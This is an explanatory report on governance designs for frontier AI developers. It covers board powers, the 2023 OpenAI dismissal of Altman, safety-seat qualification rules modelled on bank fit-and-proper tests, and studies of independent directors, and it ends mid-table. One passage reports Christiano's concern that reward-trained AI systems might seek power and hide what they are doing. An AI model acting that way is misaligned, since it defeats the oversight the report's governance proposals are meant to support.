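# Proposed Governance Designs for Developers of Advanced AI

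## What a company board does and what the proposals would change

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known independent ones, while Google DeepMind is part of a much larger group. Like other companies, they have owners, a board of directors and hired managers, and company law divides power among the three. Scholars, legislators and campaigners have proposed changing that division because they doubt that a company governed in the ordinary way will hold back a profitable but dangerous product. Some proposals would change who sits on the board or what directors are told about safety. Others would give someone the power to stop a release, and managers could not override that decision. The most ambitious would have the national government charter these companies, or regulate them as states regulate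 electricity suppliers.

### Who runs a company

American companies choose the state whose law governs their internal affairs, and OpenAI and Anthropic both chose Delaware. Shareholders own the company but do not manage it. They elect a board of directors, which has legal authority under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter to manage the business or direct the people who do. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day.

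Much of a board's detailed work is done by committees of a few directors, which handle matters such as the accounts or executive pay. In Delaware, a board can delegate nearly all of its power to a committee, but the committee cannot change the bylaws or approve mergers and other steps that require a shareholder vote. Directors learn most of what they know from managers, so even an honest, diligent director can approve a bad decision because a report was wrong. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees report.

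A company can change most of these defaults in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The charter can let one class of shares elect particular directors, give some directors more votes than others, or hand the board's powers to somebody else. Investors routinely use such rights. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms, which fund young companies in return for shares, insist on board seats and on preferred stock with special privileges, often including vetoes over major corporate actions. Reformers who want a safety veto are asking for the same kind of right, but held by different people and used for a different purpose.

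Directors have a fiduciary duty, which means they must act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, explains that courts seldom intervene. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors without a conflict of interest acted properly, and it will not second-guess a decision they made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Only gross negligence breaches the duty of care, and even then a company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages. This deference helps a reckless board as much as a cautious one that delays a model because a disaster would ruin the company.

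Directors owe loyalty to shareholders, and Miller (2023) reads the Delaware cases as settling that they may weigh outsiders' interests only where shareholders benefit too. To loosen that limit, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm have both become public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects.

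Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports a July 2026 ruling that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get the best price when control changes hands. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed cash and took it from two existing lenders on terms that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better offer. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case, holding that the directors' decision stands if they were informed and disinterested and if a person of sound judgment could have approved it. He left open whether courts might review such sales more closely in future.

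So a board may turn down money for the sake of its mission, but little compels it to. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter gives the intended beneficiaries no claim on the directors, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, before any stock market listing, so a 2% holding was worth about $17 billion. After a listing, shareholders with $2 million worth between them could sue.

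### Four decisions that matter for safety

Starting a training run commits a company to building a model whose abilities nobody fully knows in advance. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, which exposes the company's own systems to the model. Public release lets people outside the company use it. Weakening a safeguard can mean loosening a filter on dangerous requests or relaxing the company's safety framework. That framework is the company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them.

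Delaware's statute does not reserve any of these four decisions for directors. Unless a charter, bylaw or board resolution provides otherwise, these operating decisions ordinarily fall to the chief executive and the staff to whom the chief executive delegates them. For public releases at OpenAI, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough, although a safety committee of directors can halt the release.

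Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. An outside trust can appoint most of the company's directors, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on such a release.

A board with power only over release also acts late, because by then the company has trained the model and its staff may have been using it for months.

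### Harm that does not reach the accounts

The case for reform starts from an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a company worth $850 billion can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model early, but the early release carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster that costs outsiders $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, five times the gain. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so even if the disaster wipes out the company and the courts award everything it owns to the victims, their expected loss is only $8.5 billion. Because that is less than the $10 billion gain, a careful director who is loyal to shareholders could vote for the release in good conscience.

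Those figures are invented, but the same gap appears whenever the possible harm far exceeds what the company is worth or what a court could make it pay. Better-run boards do not close it, because even a board that does its ordinary job perfectly will leave most of the harm out of its decisions.

One reply is that dealing with harm is the government's job, and Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should simply pursue profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites two counterarguments from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They argue that regulation never catches every harm, and that preventing a harm inside the company is sometimes far cheaper than repairing it afterwards. For example, a power company does better not to burn coal than to clean the air later. The second point fits AI well, because nobody can reliably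 recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. The problem is not new. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, places AI in a long line of corporate inventions that could both improve lives and do massive harm, and draws lessons for AI from that history in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025).

### The pull back to profit

Hart and Zingales predict that if a founder builds a company whose board cares about outsiders, that concern will not last. They call the process amoral drift. In a company with many small shareholders, a bidder offers a high price and plans to raise profits by dropping the social commitments. Each shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Directors see this coming and drop the commitments themselves. Many directors also believe, rightly or not, that the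 law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

*Amoral Drift* adapts the theory to AI companies, which raised their early billions privately and did not have many small shareholders. In these companies, the pressure for profit comes from employees and suppliers who hold stakes in future profits. OpenAI, for example, pays its staff partly in equity, and its valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in roughly the year to February 2024. These employees and suppliers want profit as much as any investor does, and unlike an ordinary investor, they can cripple the company by walking out or cutting off its computing power. A structure that shields directors from shareholders does not protect them from this pressure.

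Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, had reached a similar conclusion earlier in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which drew lessons from the turmoil at OpenAI. Matteo Gatti, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, highlights two problems. A rival can hire a heavily constrained company's employees and have them work without the constraints, in effect buying the company without paying its shareholders. And if a company did make a watertight commitment to put safety before profit, investors would prefer companies with vaguer commitments.

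As partial remedies, *Amoral Drift* considers paying staff in shares that depend on safety goals, and raising money through debt that becomes more expensive if the company abandons its mission. The share awards require someone to measure safety, and executives nearly always hit the target in comparable schemes that tie their pay to environmental and social goals. Share awards also typically pay out after three years, while some hazards may take much longer to appear. Few investors want the special debt. Tallarita puts his hope in making safety profitable and in choosing directors who see the risks differently from the developers. But Board Agenda, a governance magazine, quotes him as concluding that company governance "cannot be a long-term substitute" for public control of catastrophic risks.

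Drift may not be inevitable. Charitable foundations own many large companies in Europe. According to research reviewed in *Amoral Drift*, these companies are relatively successful, and their ownership structure helps preserve their mission. Few of them, however, have had to raise capital as quickly as a frontier developer.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board was well protected from investors. A nonprofit controlled the subsidiaries that raised money and employed staff. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, a leading scientist at the company; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

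On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. According to Fan and Nguyen, sources were telling reporters by the next day that the board wanted both men back because investors and employees were pressing for their return. On 19 November the directors instead named Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days.

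Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied its computing power. On 20 November it announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. The signers said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Their savings were also at risk because, according to *Amoral Drift*, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering writing the company's equity down to zero. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, signed a letter supporting his return, and testified in 2026 that he did so to try to save the company from destruction.

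On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo was the only existing director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

That month the new board also received the findings of WilmerHale, a law firm that had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, though Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him, and that they had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman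 respond to their concerns. OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The committee that commissioned the review belonged to the board that had replaced the one under review.

Later testimony makes trust and safety look harder to separate. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case came to trial in 2026. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Altman testified that he was an honest businessperson. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026),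 so the verdict does not resolve these conflicting accounts. Still, directors who rely largely on the chief executive's reports to understand a company cannot oversee safety once they stop believing those reports.

The board had full legal authority but lost within days. *Amoral Drift* speculatively attributes this to the profit stakes of staff and Microsoft. WilmerHale's findings suggest that the board handled the dismissal poorly, and the staff letter accused the directors of incompetence. Both explanations may be true. A slower and better-explained dismissal might have kept more of the staff on the board's side, but Microsoft could still have offered all of them jobs.

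### Five questions to put to any design

1. Who appoints the people with the power, and who can remove them? OpenAI's directors had no shareholders above them, yet staff and investors forced most of them out. The formal answer and the practical one can differ.

2. What do they know? If everything reaches them through the managers they oversee, a strong power may sit unused because nobody learns that the moment for it has come.

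3. What can they stop? A good answer names which of the four decisions the power covers and whether managers can go round it. Dismissing the chief executive is the bluntest form of control, and in 2023 it was the one that OpenAI's board reached for.

4. To whom do they answer? Directors whom no investor can touch may end up answerable to nobody. In a public benefit corporation only sizeable shareholders can enforce the balance. In a Delaware charity, generally only fellow directors and the state's attorney general can sue.

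5. What happens when staff or investors threaten to leave? Paying people in cash rather than shares would weaken the motive, and a contract for computing power that survives a boardroom dispute would remove one threat. Neither stops a competitor from hiring the whole research team. A rule that binds every developer at once does more, because those who leave would find the same limits at the next company, at least within the reach of the same law.

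## Setting qualifications for directors

A qualification rule limits who can become a director of a frontier developer, regardless of who appoints them. Delaware law requires only that a director be a human being, but it lets a company add requirements in its charter or bylaws. Banks and, to a lesser extent, listed companies face stricter rules imposed from outside. The strictest kind of rule is the fit-and-proper test, in which someone, often a regulator, checks that a person has the competence, integrity and freedom from conflicts that the post requires.

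A drafter has to decide what candidates must know, which ties disqualify them, and who checks. The rule must also cover directors after their appointment, because a qualified director could later buy shares in a rival.

### What a director must know

Congress wrote the best-known American rule after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to make companies disclose whether their audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, includes a financial expert. A company may go without one but must explain why. A company that has one must name the person and state whether he or she is independent of management.

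According to the SEC's final rule (2003), the draft required a financial expert to have a background as an accountant, auditor or finance chief, or something equivalent, and direct experience of preparing or auditing comparable accounts. More of the 200-odd comment letters dealt with this definition than with any other part of the proposal. Companies warned that small firms would struggle to find such a person, and some writers pointed out that directors oversee accounts rather than prepare them.

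The SEC loosened its definition of an audit committee financial expert. One person must still have all five attributes on the SEC's list, according to FindLaw's *Should I Accept that Invitation to be an Audit Committee Financial Expert?* But the review *Audit Committee Financial Experts* notes that finance or supervisory experience now counts alongside accounting. The law firm Perkins Coie called the new definition "more realistic" in *Financial Experts and Codes of Ethics* (2003). It is also much easier to meet, since an executive who has supervised accountants can qualify.

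A rule for directors of AI developers involves the same choice. If it requires experience training or testing a large model, nearly everyone who qualifies will have worked for one of the companies it covers. If it accepts anyone who has managed technical staff, many Silicon Valley executives will qualify.

California avoided the choice by leaving the term undefined. Pacific Gas and Electric, the state's largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its power lines started deadly fires. That July the state enacted *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019), which lets a utility obtain a yearly safety certificate. One condition is a board safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience", in the current text published by FindLaw, and that section does not explain what experience is relevant. The utility submits documents, and the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure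 Safety normally has 90 days to issue the certificate if they meet the conditions. Utilities want it because, when they ask to charge customers for the cost of a fire, regulators presume that a certified utility behaved reasonably unless somebody raises serious doubt.

The qualification is weak, but the reporting attached to it is worth copying. Every quarter the utility must file a statement of the safety committee's recommendations and how far it has carried out those from the previous quarter. The public can read these statements, and the office must audit any it has reason to doubt. A committee of partly qualified directors may do more good by giving its advice publicly than an expert committee would by advising the company in private.

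Banks face the most precise rule. The European Central Bank (ECB) has approved the directors of the euro area's largest banks since November 2014, and its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) explains how it judges them on experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, available time and what they add to the board as a whole. A non-executive director should have three recent years in senior management, and a chair should have ten. Anyone who meets the threshold ordinarily counts as experienced enough. A candidate who misses it can still be approved if the bank shows that the candidate has something the board needs, such as knowledge of information technology, and commits to training. Every director also needs basic knowledge of seven subjects, including risk management, accounting and the bank's regulatory framework.

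The ECB's combination suits a frontier developer better than a single expert seat. Every director would learn the basics, such as what a dangerous-capability test can and cannot detect, and a few would meet a higher, written standard. Experience outside AI could also meet that standard. Someone who has spent a career judging whether reactors or medicines are safe enough to use knows how companies present bad results to the people who can stop them.

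### Ties that should rule a candidate out

An independent director is one who is not an employee and has no material financial tie to the company or its managers. That definition leaves out most of the ties that matter in AI, where a candidate may have no stake in the company but hold shares in a rival, advise a fund that has invested in the company, or work for its chip supplier.

The ECB's list is wider. The ECB presumes a conflict where a candidate has, or had in the past two years, a business or professional relationship with the bank or with its clients, suppliers or competitors. The list also covers large debts to the bank, lawsuits against it, recent high political office, and personal relationships with fellow directors, senior staff or major shareholders. The same criteria apply to the candidate's spouse, children, parents and household.

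The ECB normally treats a shareholding as material above 1%, a threshold that would not work for AI companies. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a candidate could own more than $8 billion of the company and stay below it. A percentage measures the director's influence over the company, but the concern here is the company's influence over the director, which depends on how much of the director's wealth is at stake. A ban on any holding, with an exception for diversified funds, is simpler to write and harder to get around.

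Under the ECB's approach, a conflict of interest rarely disqualifies a candidate. The bank can propose a remedy, and the ECB can require the candidate to sell shares, resign from another post, observe a cooling-off period or stay out of particular decisions. Most of these remedies would also suit AI developers. The exception is staying out of decisions, because a safety director who had to leave whenever the board discussed a release that could affect the share price would miss the meetings where the role matters most.

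Friendship is the hardest tie to define. The ECB asks candidates to describe "any personal relationship" with the people on its list, which would cover nearly everyone in AI, where researchers have shared offices, houses and investors for 15 years. A workable rule would bar relatives, partners and members of the same household, make candidates disclose friendships, and let the screener decide which are too close.

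OpenAI's board in 2023 shows why directors' ties to the company deserve as much attention as their knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, who helped dismiss Sam Altman and then backed his return, understood the technology as well as any director could, but he was also an employee. A director with no job or colleagues there would have found it easier to stand by the decision, though formal independence doesn't guarantee that a director will do so. The ECB distinguishes it from "independence of mind", the courage to challenge colleagues and resist groupthink, and accepts that the latter shows only once a person is in the role.

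### Who checks, and what happens afterwards

Under the financial-expert rule, the board assesses its own members. The eCFR's current *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance* requires companies to disclose what the board "has determined", and the SEC made clear that a board may not decline to decide. Self-assessment is cheap and quick, but it leaves the decision to people who may not want a colleague who would challenge them.

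The ECB makes the decision itself. It can interview candidates, and it must hear the people concerned before ruling against them, as Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers* explains. Ireland's central bank goes further in separating the people who assess candidates from those who decide. After a review by Andrea Enria, a former head of banking supervision at the ECB, it set up a single vetting unit in January 2025 and a decisions committee under a deputy governor two months later, according to Arthur Cox's *Central Bank’s gatekeeping expectations across firms and individuals*.

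A state without a suitable regulator could divide the job among existing offices. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution E-5213* (2022) describes such a division for a three-year seat on the independent committee that reviews safety at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The commission's president picked candidates, the commission was to ratify the list, and the state's attorney general would appoint from it. The plant's operator had no vote at any stage.

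Britain adds personal responsibility to the screening. Its Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 under the Financial Services and Markets Act, requires a bank to get regulators' approval before a chief executive, finance chief or chair of the board's risk committee starts work. Most other outside directors need no advance approval. Each application includes a statement of the person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the responsible manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank must also check at least once a year that its senior managers are still fit for their posts.

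For an AI company, the statement of responsibilities may be the most useful part, because it could make one named director answerable for ensuring that the safety committee sees test results before each release. However, some good candidates will decline the role. The SEC heard the same concern about its named experts and added a safe harbour, a clause meant to ensure that the title alone brings no extra liability.

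Unqualified directors must be removed, and the European Central Bank can remove one at any time, according to JD Supra's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments*. But a qualified director who has just blocked a profitable product needs protection from being dismissed without cause. Delaware law normally allows such dismissals, but if the company divides its board into groups whose terms end in different years, shareholders can remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

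### How often candidates fail

The ECB received 1,672 fit-and-proper cases from large banks in 2025, about two-thirds of them for non-executive directors and their equivalents. It had concerns in about 41% of its assessments, most often about time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest. Around 9% of its decisions included conditions, obligations or recommendations. Banks withdrew 30 applications, under 2% of the year's cases, after the ECB raised serious doubts. This is the closest figure to a refusal rate, because banks tend to withdraw a candidate before a formal rejection. The average case took 113 days.

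A low refusal rate may mean that the test is a formality, or that banks no longer put forward people who would fail. Some evidence suggests that the screening detects real problems. Van Breemen, Faella and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of the SSM’s fitness and propriety work for banks’ performance*, studied 15,537 appointments between 2014 and 2023 and found that banks earned lower returns on their assets after appointing people about whom supervisors had concerns. The effect came from the serious cases, in which supervisors had attached a remedy. They found no fall in returns where the remedy was legally binding, but weaker returns where it was only a non-binding recommendation.

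The study appeared in the ECB's own working-paper series. Struggling banks may also attract weaker candidates, which would produce much the same pattern. The study measures profit, but a safety director at an AI company might do the job well and reduce profits. The difference between binding and non-binding remedies carries over best to AI companies, so if a candidate has to sell shares, the rule should make the sale mandatory.

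### Are there enough experts, and would they help?

In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026), partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, doubt that most boards need an AI expert. They write mainly for ordinary companies that use AI. They argue that few people combine deep AI knowledge with the skills of a public-company director, and that those who do often have investments or business relationships in the industry. Other directors may also defer to the expert and stop learning about AI. They would instead have every director reach a basic level of AI literacy and rely on managers and outside advisers for further expertise.

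Directors with AI expertise are scarce across the economy. *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (Hawkins, 2026) cites a finding that only 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI-related expertise. But there are few frontier developers, and if six of them reserved three seats each, they would need 18 people. Their main problem is a shortage of experts without ties, and its severity depends largely on the length of the look-back period.

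Paul Christiano, for example, led work at OpenAI on aligning language models, or getting them to do what people intend, and left in 2021 to found a research organisation that studies the same problem. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. A lifetime ban on former employees would have excluded him, but the ECB's two-year period would not have. He does not say in his public statement whether he still has a financial stake in the company, which a written rule would have required him to disclose.

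In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He fears that progress could speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research unaided. Developers already train their systems to maximize reward, which might lead the systems to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it "rises to the occasion".

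An ordinary nominating committee might well have called such a candidate a poor fit. This is a reason for someone other than management to screen candidates, and for a rule that covers their ties and competence but not their opinions.

Christiano also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify. His warning bears on the deference objection, because an expert's presence on the board can reassure the public as easily as it quiets the other directors, whether or not the expert is right. Boards can reduce deference among directors by appointing two or three specialists with different backgrounds, so that the others hear them disagree, and by training the other directors well enough to follow the argument.

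The case for relying on outside advisers is weaker at frontier AI developers. Gesser and colleagues point to Delaware's protection for directors who rely in good faith on others, including carefully chosen outside experts. But that protection does nothing for the public if the advice was wrong. Managers often choose the advisers and frame the question, and an adviser has no vote. Gesser and colleagues accept that AI is so fundamental to a very small share of companies that their boards need an expert, and frontier developers plainly belong in that group. Their objection still has force against a board with one expert whose colleagues understand little about AI, which is the arrangement a company will tend towards if the law requires "at least one" expert.

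### Screening three candidates

A rule that draws on these precedents might read as follows. All its numbers are choices that a drafter could change.

1. Three seats on the board are safety seats. Each holder must have spent five of the past ten years training or testing advanced AI models, or deciding whether a hazardous technology was safe enough to use. The three must include at least one person from each background.
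2. No holder, and nobody in the holder's household, may own shares or profit rights in the company, a rival developer, or a major investor or supplier. Diversified funds are exempt.
3. No holder may have worked for or taken fees from any of these in the past two years, or be a relative or close friend of an executive.
4. Candidates may sell shares to qualify. The screener may waive the two-year wait for a supplier or an investor, with published reasons, but not for the company or a rival.
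5. An outside screener hears the candidate and decides within 60 days.
6. New directors complete training within six months and report any new tie within 14 days. They serve staggered three-year terms, with a fresh screening before each renewal.

The first candidate tested models at the company for seven years, left 30 months ago and still owns shares worth $12 million. She meets the standard for competence and left long enough ago. Her shares are the problem, although in a company valued like OpenAI they would be about 0.0014% of the total, far below the ECB's 1% threshold. She agrees to sell, but because the company is unlisted, she has to wait eight months for its next staff share sale or ask managers to buy her out early. An early buyout would be a $12 million favour from the people she is meant to oversee. The rule needs another clause giving her the right to sell at a price set by a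 formula.

The next candidate is a retired nuclear-safety regulator who licensed reactors for 22 years. She has never worked in AI and meets the standard through the second route. Since retiring, she has earned $40,000 advising a utility that supplies power to the company's data centres. The screener could reasonably waive the wait if she ends the contract, because the fee is small and a utility adviser gains little from an early model release. Without the waiver rule, this minor tie would exclude her for two years. She would need more training than the researcher, particularly in what the company's tests measure.

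The retired bank chief has passed the ECB's test and would probably count as a financial expert on an American audit committee. Of the three, he is the most conventional choice under existing rules for listed companies and banks. He does not qualify here because he has never judged the safety of a hazardous technology, and because he and the company's chief executive have taken family holidays together for years, a tie that no waiver covers. The board could still give him an ordinary seat, where his knowledge of accounts would be useful.

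The company can fill one safety seat now and another in eight months, but it has nobody for the third. A company that disliked the rule might be content to leave seats empty. The draft therefore needs a deadline with a consequence. For example, the company could be barred from releasing a more capable model if a safety seat has been empty for 180 days. That would allow time for a search and a 60-day screening, though perhaps not for a screening as long as the ECB's average.

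## What studies show about independent and expert directors

The draft rule for safety seats is based on the assumption that independent directors with relevant expertise will govern a company better. Economists have tested that assumption on ordinary companies for decades. They have found little evidence that independence alone raises profits, and their findings on expertise conflict. Nearly all of them judged boards by investors' gains or losses, whereas a safety director is meant to protect people who own no shares.

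### Independence and profit

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) was the first large long-term study of whether companies with more independent boards perform better. For 934 of the largest American companies, Bhagat and Black measured how far independent directors outnumbered insiders on each board in early 1991 and compared that with the company's financial results and growth from 1985 to 1995. Companies with more independent boards did no better than the rest. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but the study found no evidence that this helped.

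Comparing companies that have independent directors with those that don't can mislead, because struggling companies change their boards. Suppose that new independent directors raise a company's profit margin by two percentage points, but only companies whose margins have fallen by five points appoint them. A researcher who compares boards and margins in a single year will find that companies with independent boards trail the rest by three points, and could conclude that independence does harm. Economists call this problem endogeneity. It arises when the factor being studied depends on the outcome, or on something else that also affects the outcome. For example, a founder who runs a fast-growing company may keep outsiders off the board, so insider boards and growth go together even if neither causes the other.

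Independence seems to matter more when a board has to dismiss someone. Velikonja (2014), in *The Political Economy of Board Independence*, cites a later article by Bhagat and Black, which found that boards with at least 60% independent directors were more likely to replace the chief executive. She also reports that boards with only one insider do not outperform boards with a simple majority of independent directors on any measure, and that some studies found they did worse. The gain from independence probably comes from the first outside directors, and filling the last few seats with outsiders probably adds little.

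### Boards that the law changed

To measure the effects of independent directors, researchers need a change in boards that companies did not choose. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act provided one by requiring every listed company to fill its audit committee entirely with independent directors. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then required an independent majority on the whole board. Some companies already complied, but the rest had to find new directors whether or not they were in trouble.

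Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used that difference as an instrument, meaning something that affects company performance only by changing the make-up of the board. They first estimated how far the rules pushed each company's board towards independence, then compared only that part of the change with the company's performance, leaving out changes the company made for its own reasons.

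A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues covered 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. In 2000, 36% of them fell short of the coming rules. The share of companies with an independent majority then rose from about 76% to 94% in five years. On average, the extra outsiders neither helped nor hurt, but they helped at companies whose business was easy for an outsider to learn about and hurt where it was hard. Duchin and colleagues judged this by how many stock analysts followed the company, how wrong the analysts' profit forecasts were, and how much the forecasts varied.

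A typical increase in outside directors (one standard deviation) raised yearly earnings by 1.6 cents per dollar of assets where information about the company was easy to get, and lowered them by 2.2 cents where it was hard to get. The company's market value relative to its assets rose 11% in the first group and fell 17.8% in the second. The study's explanation is that outsiders have less reason than managers to protect managers, but they also know less, and a badly informed board can push a company into mistakes. Because the opposite effects can cancel out, they would also explain why earlier researchers kept finding no effect.

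This is much better evidence than a plain comparison, but the companies that fell short in 2000 may have differed from the others in ways that affected their later profits. Sarbanes-Oxley also tightened accounting controls at the same time, which may have cost the two groups different amounts. The largest companies provide little of this evidence because, according to Velikonja, 97% of the S&P 500 already had fully independent audit committees by 2002.

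*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes a way to check such results. The new rules defined independence so that companies could relabel some sitting directors from "non-independent" to "independent". Companies that complied this way serve as a placebo group, because they went through the same legal change as companies that replaced directors, but their boards stayed the same. If a safety-seat rule had a loose definition, a company could likewise relabel its directors and report full compliance.

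In *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, Bhagat and Bolton (2013) studied companies from 1998 to 2007 and found that greater board independence was associated with worse operating performance before 2002 and better performance afterwards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may have made independent boards more effective, or the companies it forced to change may have been those with the most to gain. Either explanation gives drafters reason to be wary of any single estimate.

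### Banks in the financial crisis

Banks are a closer precedent for AI developers than most companies are, because a bank's collapse hurts people who never invested in it. The 2007–08 crisis also hit hundreds of banks at once, and few had chosen their directors with such a shock in mind.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. They recorded each firm's board as of December 2006 and tracked its share returns until September 2008. The firms' shares lost 29% on average. After controlling for size, debt, industry and country, firms with a proportion of independent directors ten percentage points higher lost about four percentage points more on average.

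One of the two explanations tested was that independent directors had encouraged managers to take more risk before the crisis. But firms with more independent boards had been no more likely to default, by the usual market estimate, and their shares had been no more volatile. Firms with more institutional investors, such as mutual and pension funds, had taken more risk on both measures and also lost more.

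The evidence supported the other explanation. During the crisis, 57 of the firms sold new shares to rebuild their capital, and firms with more independent boards raised more. Selling shares at very low prices is expensive for existing shareholders. In the three days around an announcement, a firm's shares fell about 2.3% relative to the market, while the cost of insuring its debt against default also fell, so lenders gained at shareholders' expense. When Erkens and colleagues excluded the firms that had raised capital, the link between board independence and losses was no longer statistically significant. Firms that raised capital were also somewhat less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis.

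The four-point loss was therefore bad only for shareholders. A depositor, or a taxpayer who might have to rescue the bank, would have wanted the board to make that decision. Of the board decisions in these studies, it comes closest to what a safety director should do, which is to accept a definite cost to the owners in return for a smaller chance of disaster. It also fits an older conjecture by Hermalin and Weisbach, cited by Erkens and colleagues, that independence matters mostly for rare decisions and in crises.

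This evidence has two limitations. Erkens and colleagues counted every director who was not a full-time employee as independent, so an executive of a major supplier would qualify. Regulators were also pressing banks to hold more capital, which gave cautious directors support that directors of AI developers may lack.

American studies found similar results on independence. *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) followed between 193 and 322 American banks a year from 2003 to 2008 and found that those with more independent boards had less volatile shares. It also cites Shams Pathan's 2009 study of American bank holding companies from 1997 to 2004, in which larger and more independent boards were associated with lower risk. Independent directors did not generally take more risk, but institutional owners and financial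 experts did.

### Why experts accepted more risk

Minton and colleagues counted independent directors as financial experts if they worked in a financial firm, held a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as accounting or economics, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the banks had none. Two of JP Morgan Chase's 12 independent directors were financial experts when the crisis began.

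The results were awkward for the many reformers who blamed the financial crisis on boards that did not understand finance. Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts on their boards had more volatile shares, and among larger banks, those with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses. Banks with more experts had better share performance in 2006. Over 2007 and 2008, when the average bank's shares fell 40%, a typical increase in expertise was associated with a further fall of 5%. After controlling for how heavily each bank had lent on property, this association disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger half of the banks.

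A hypothetical bank with $100 million in assets illustrates why experts might behave this way. The bank owes insured depositors $92 million, and shareholders own the remaining $8 million. It can make safe loans or take a gamble with even odds of success.

| | Bank's assets | Shareholders have | Deposit insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $100m | $8m | $0 |
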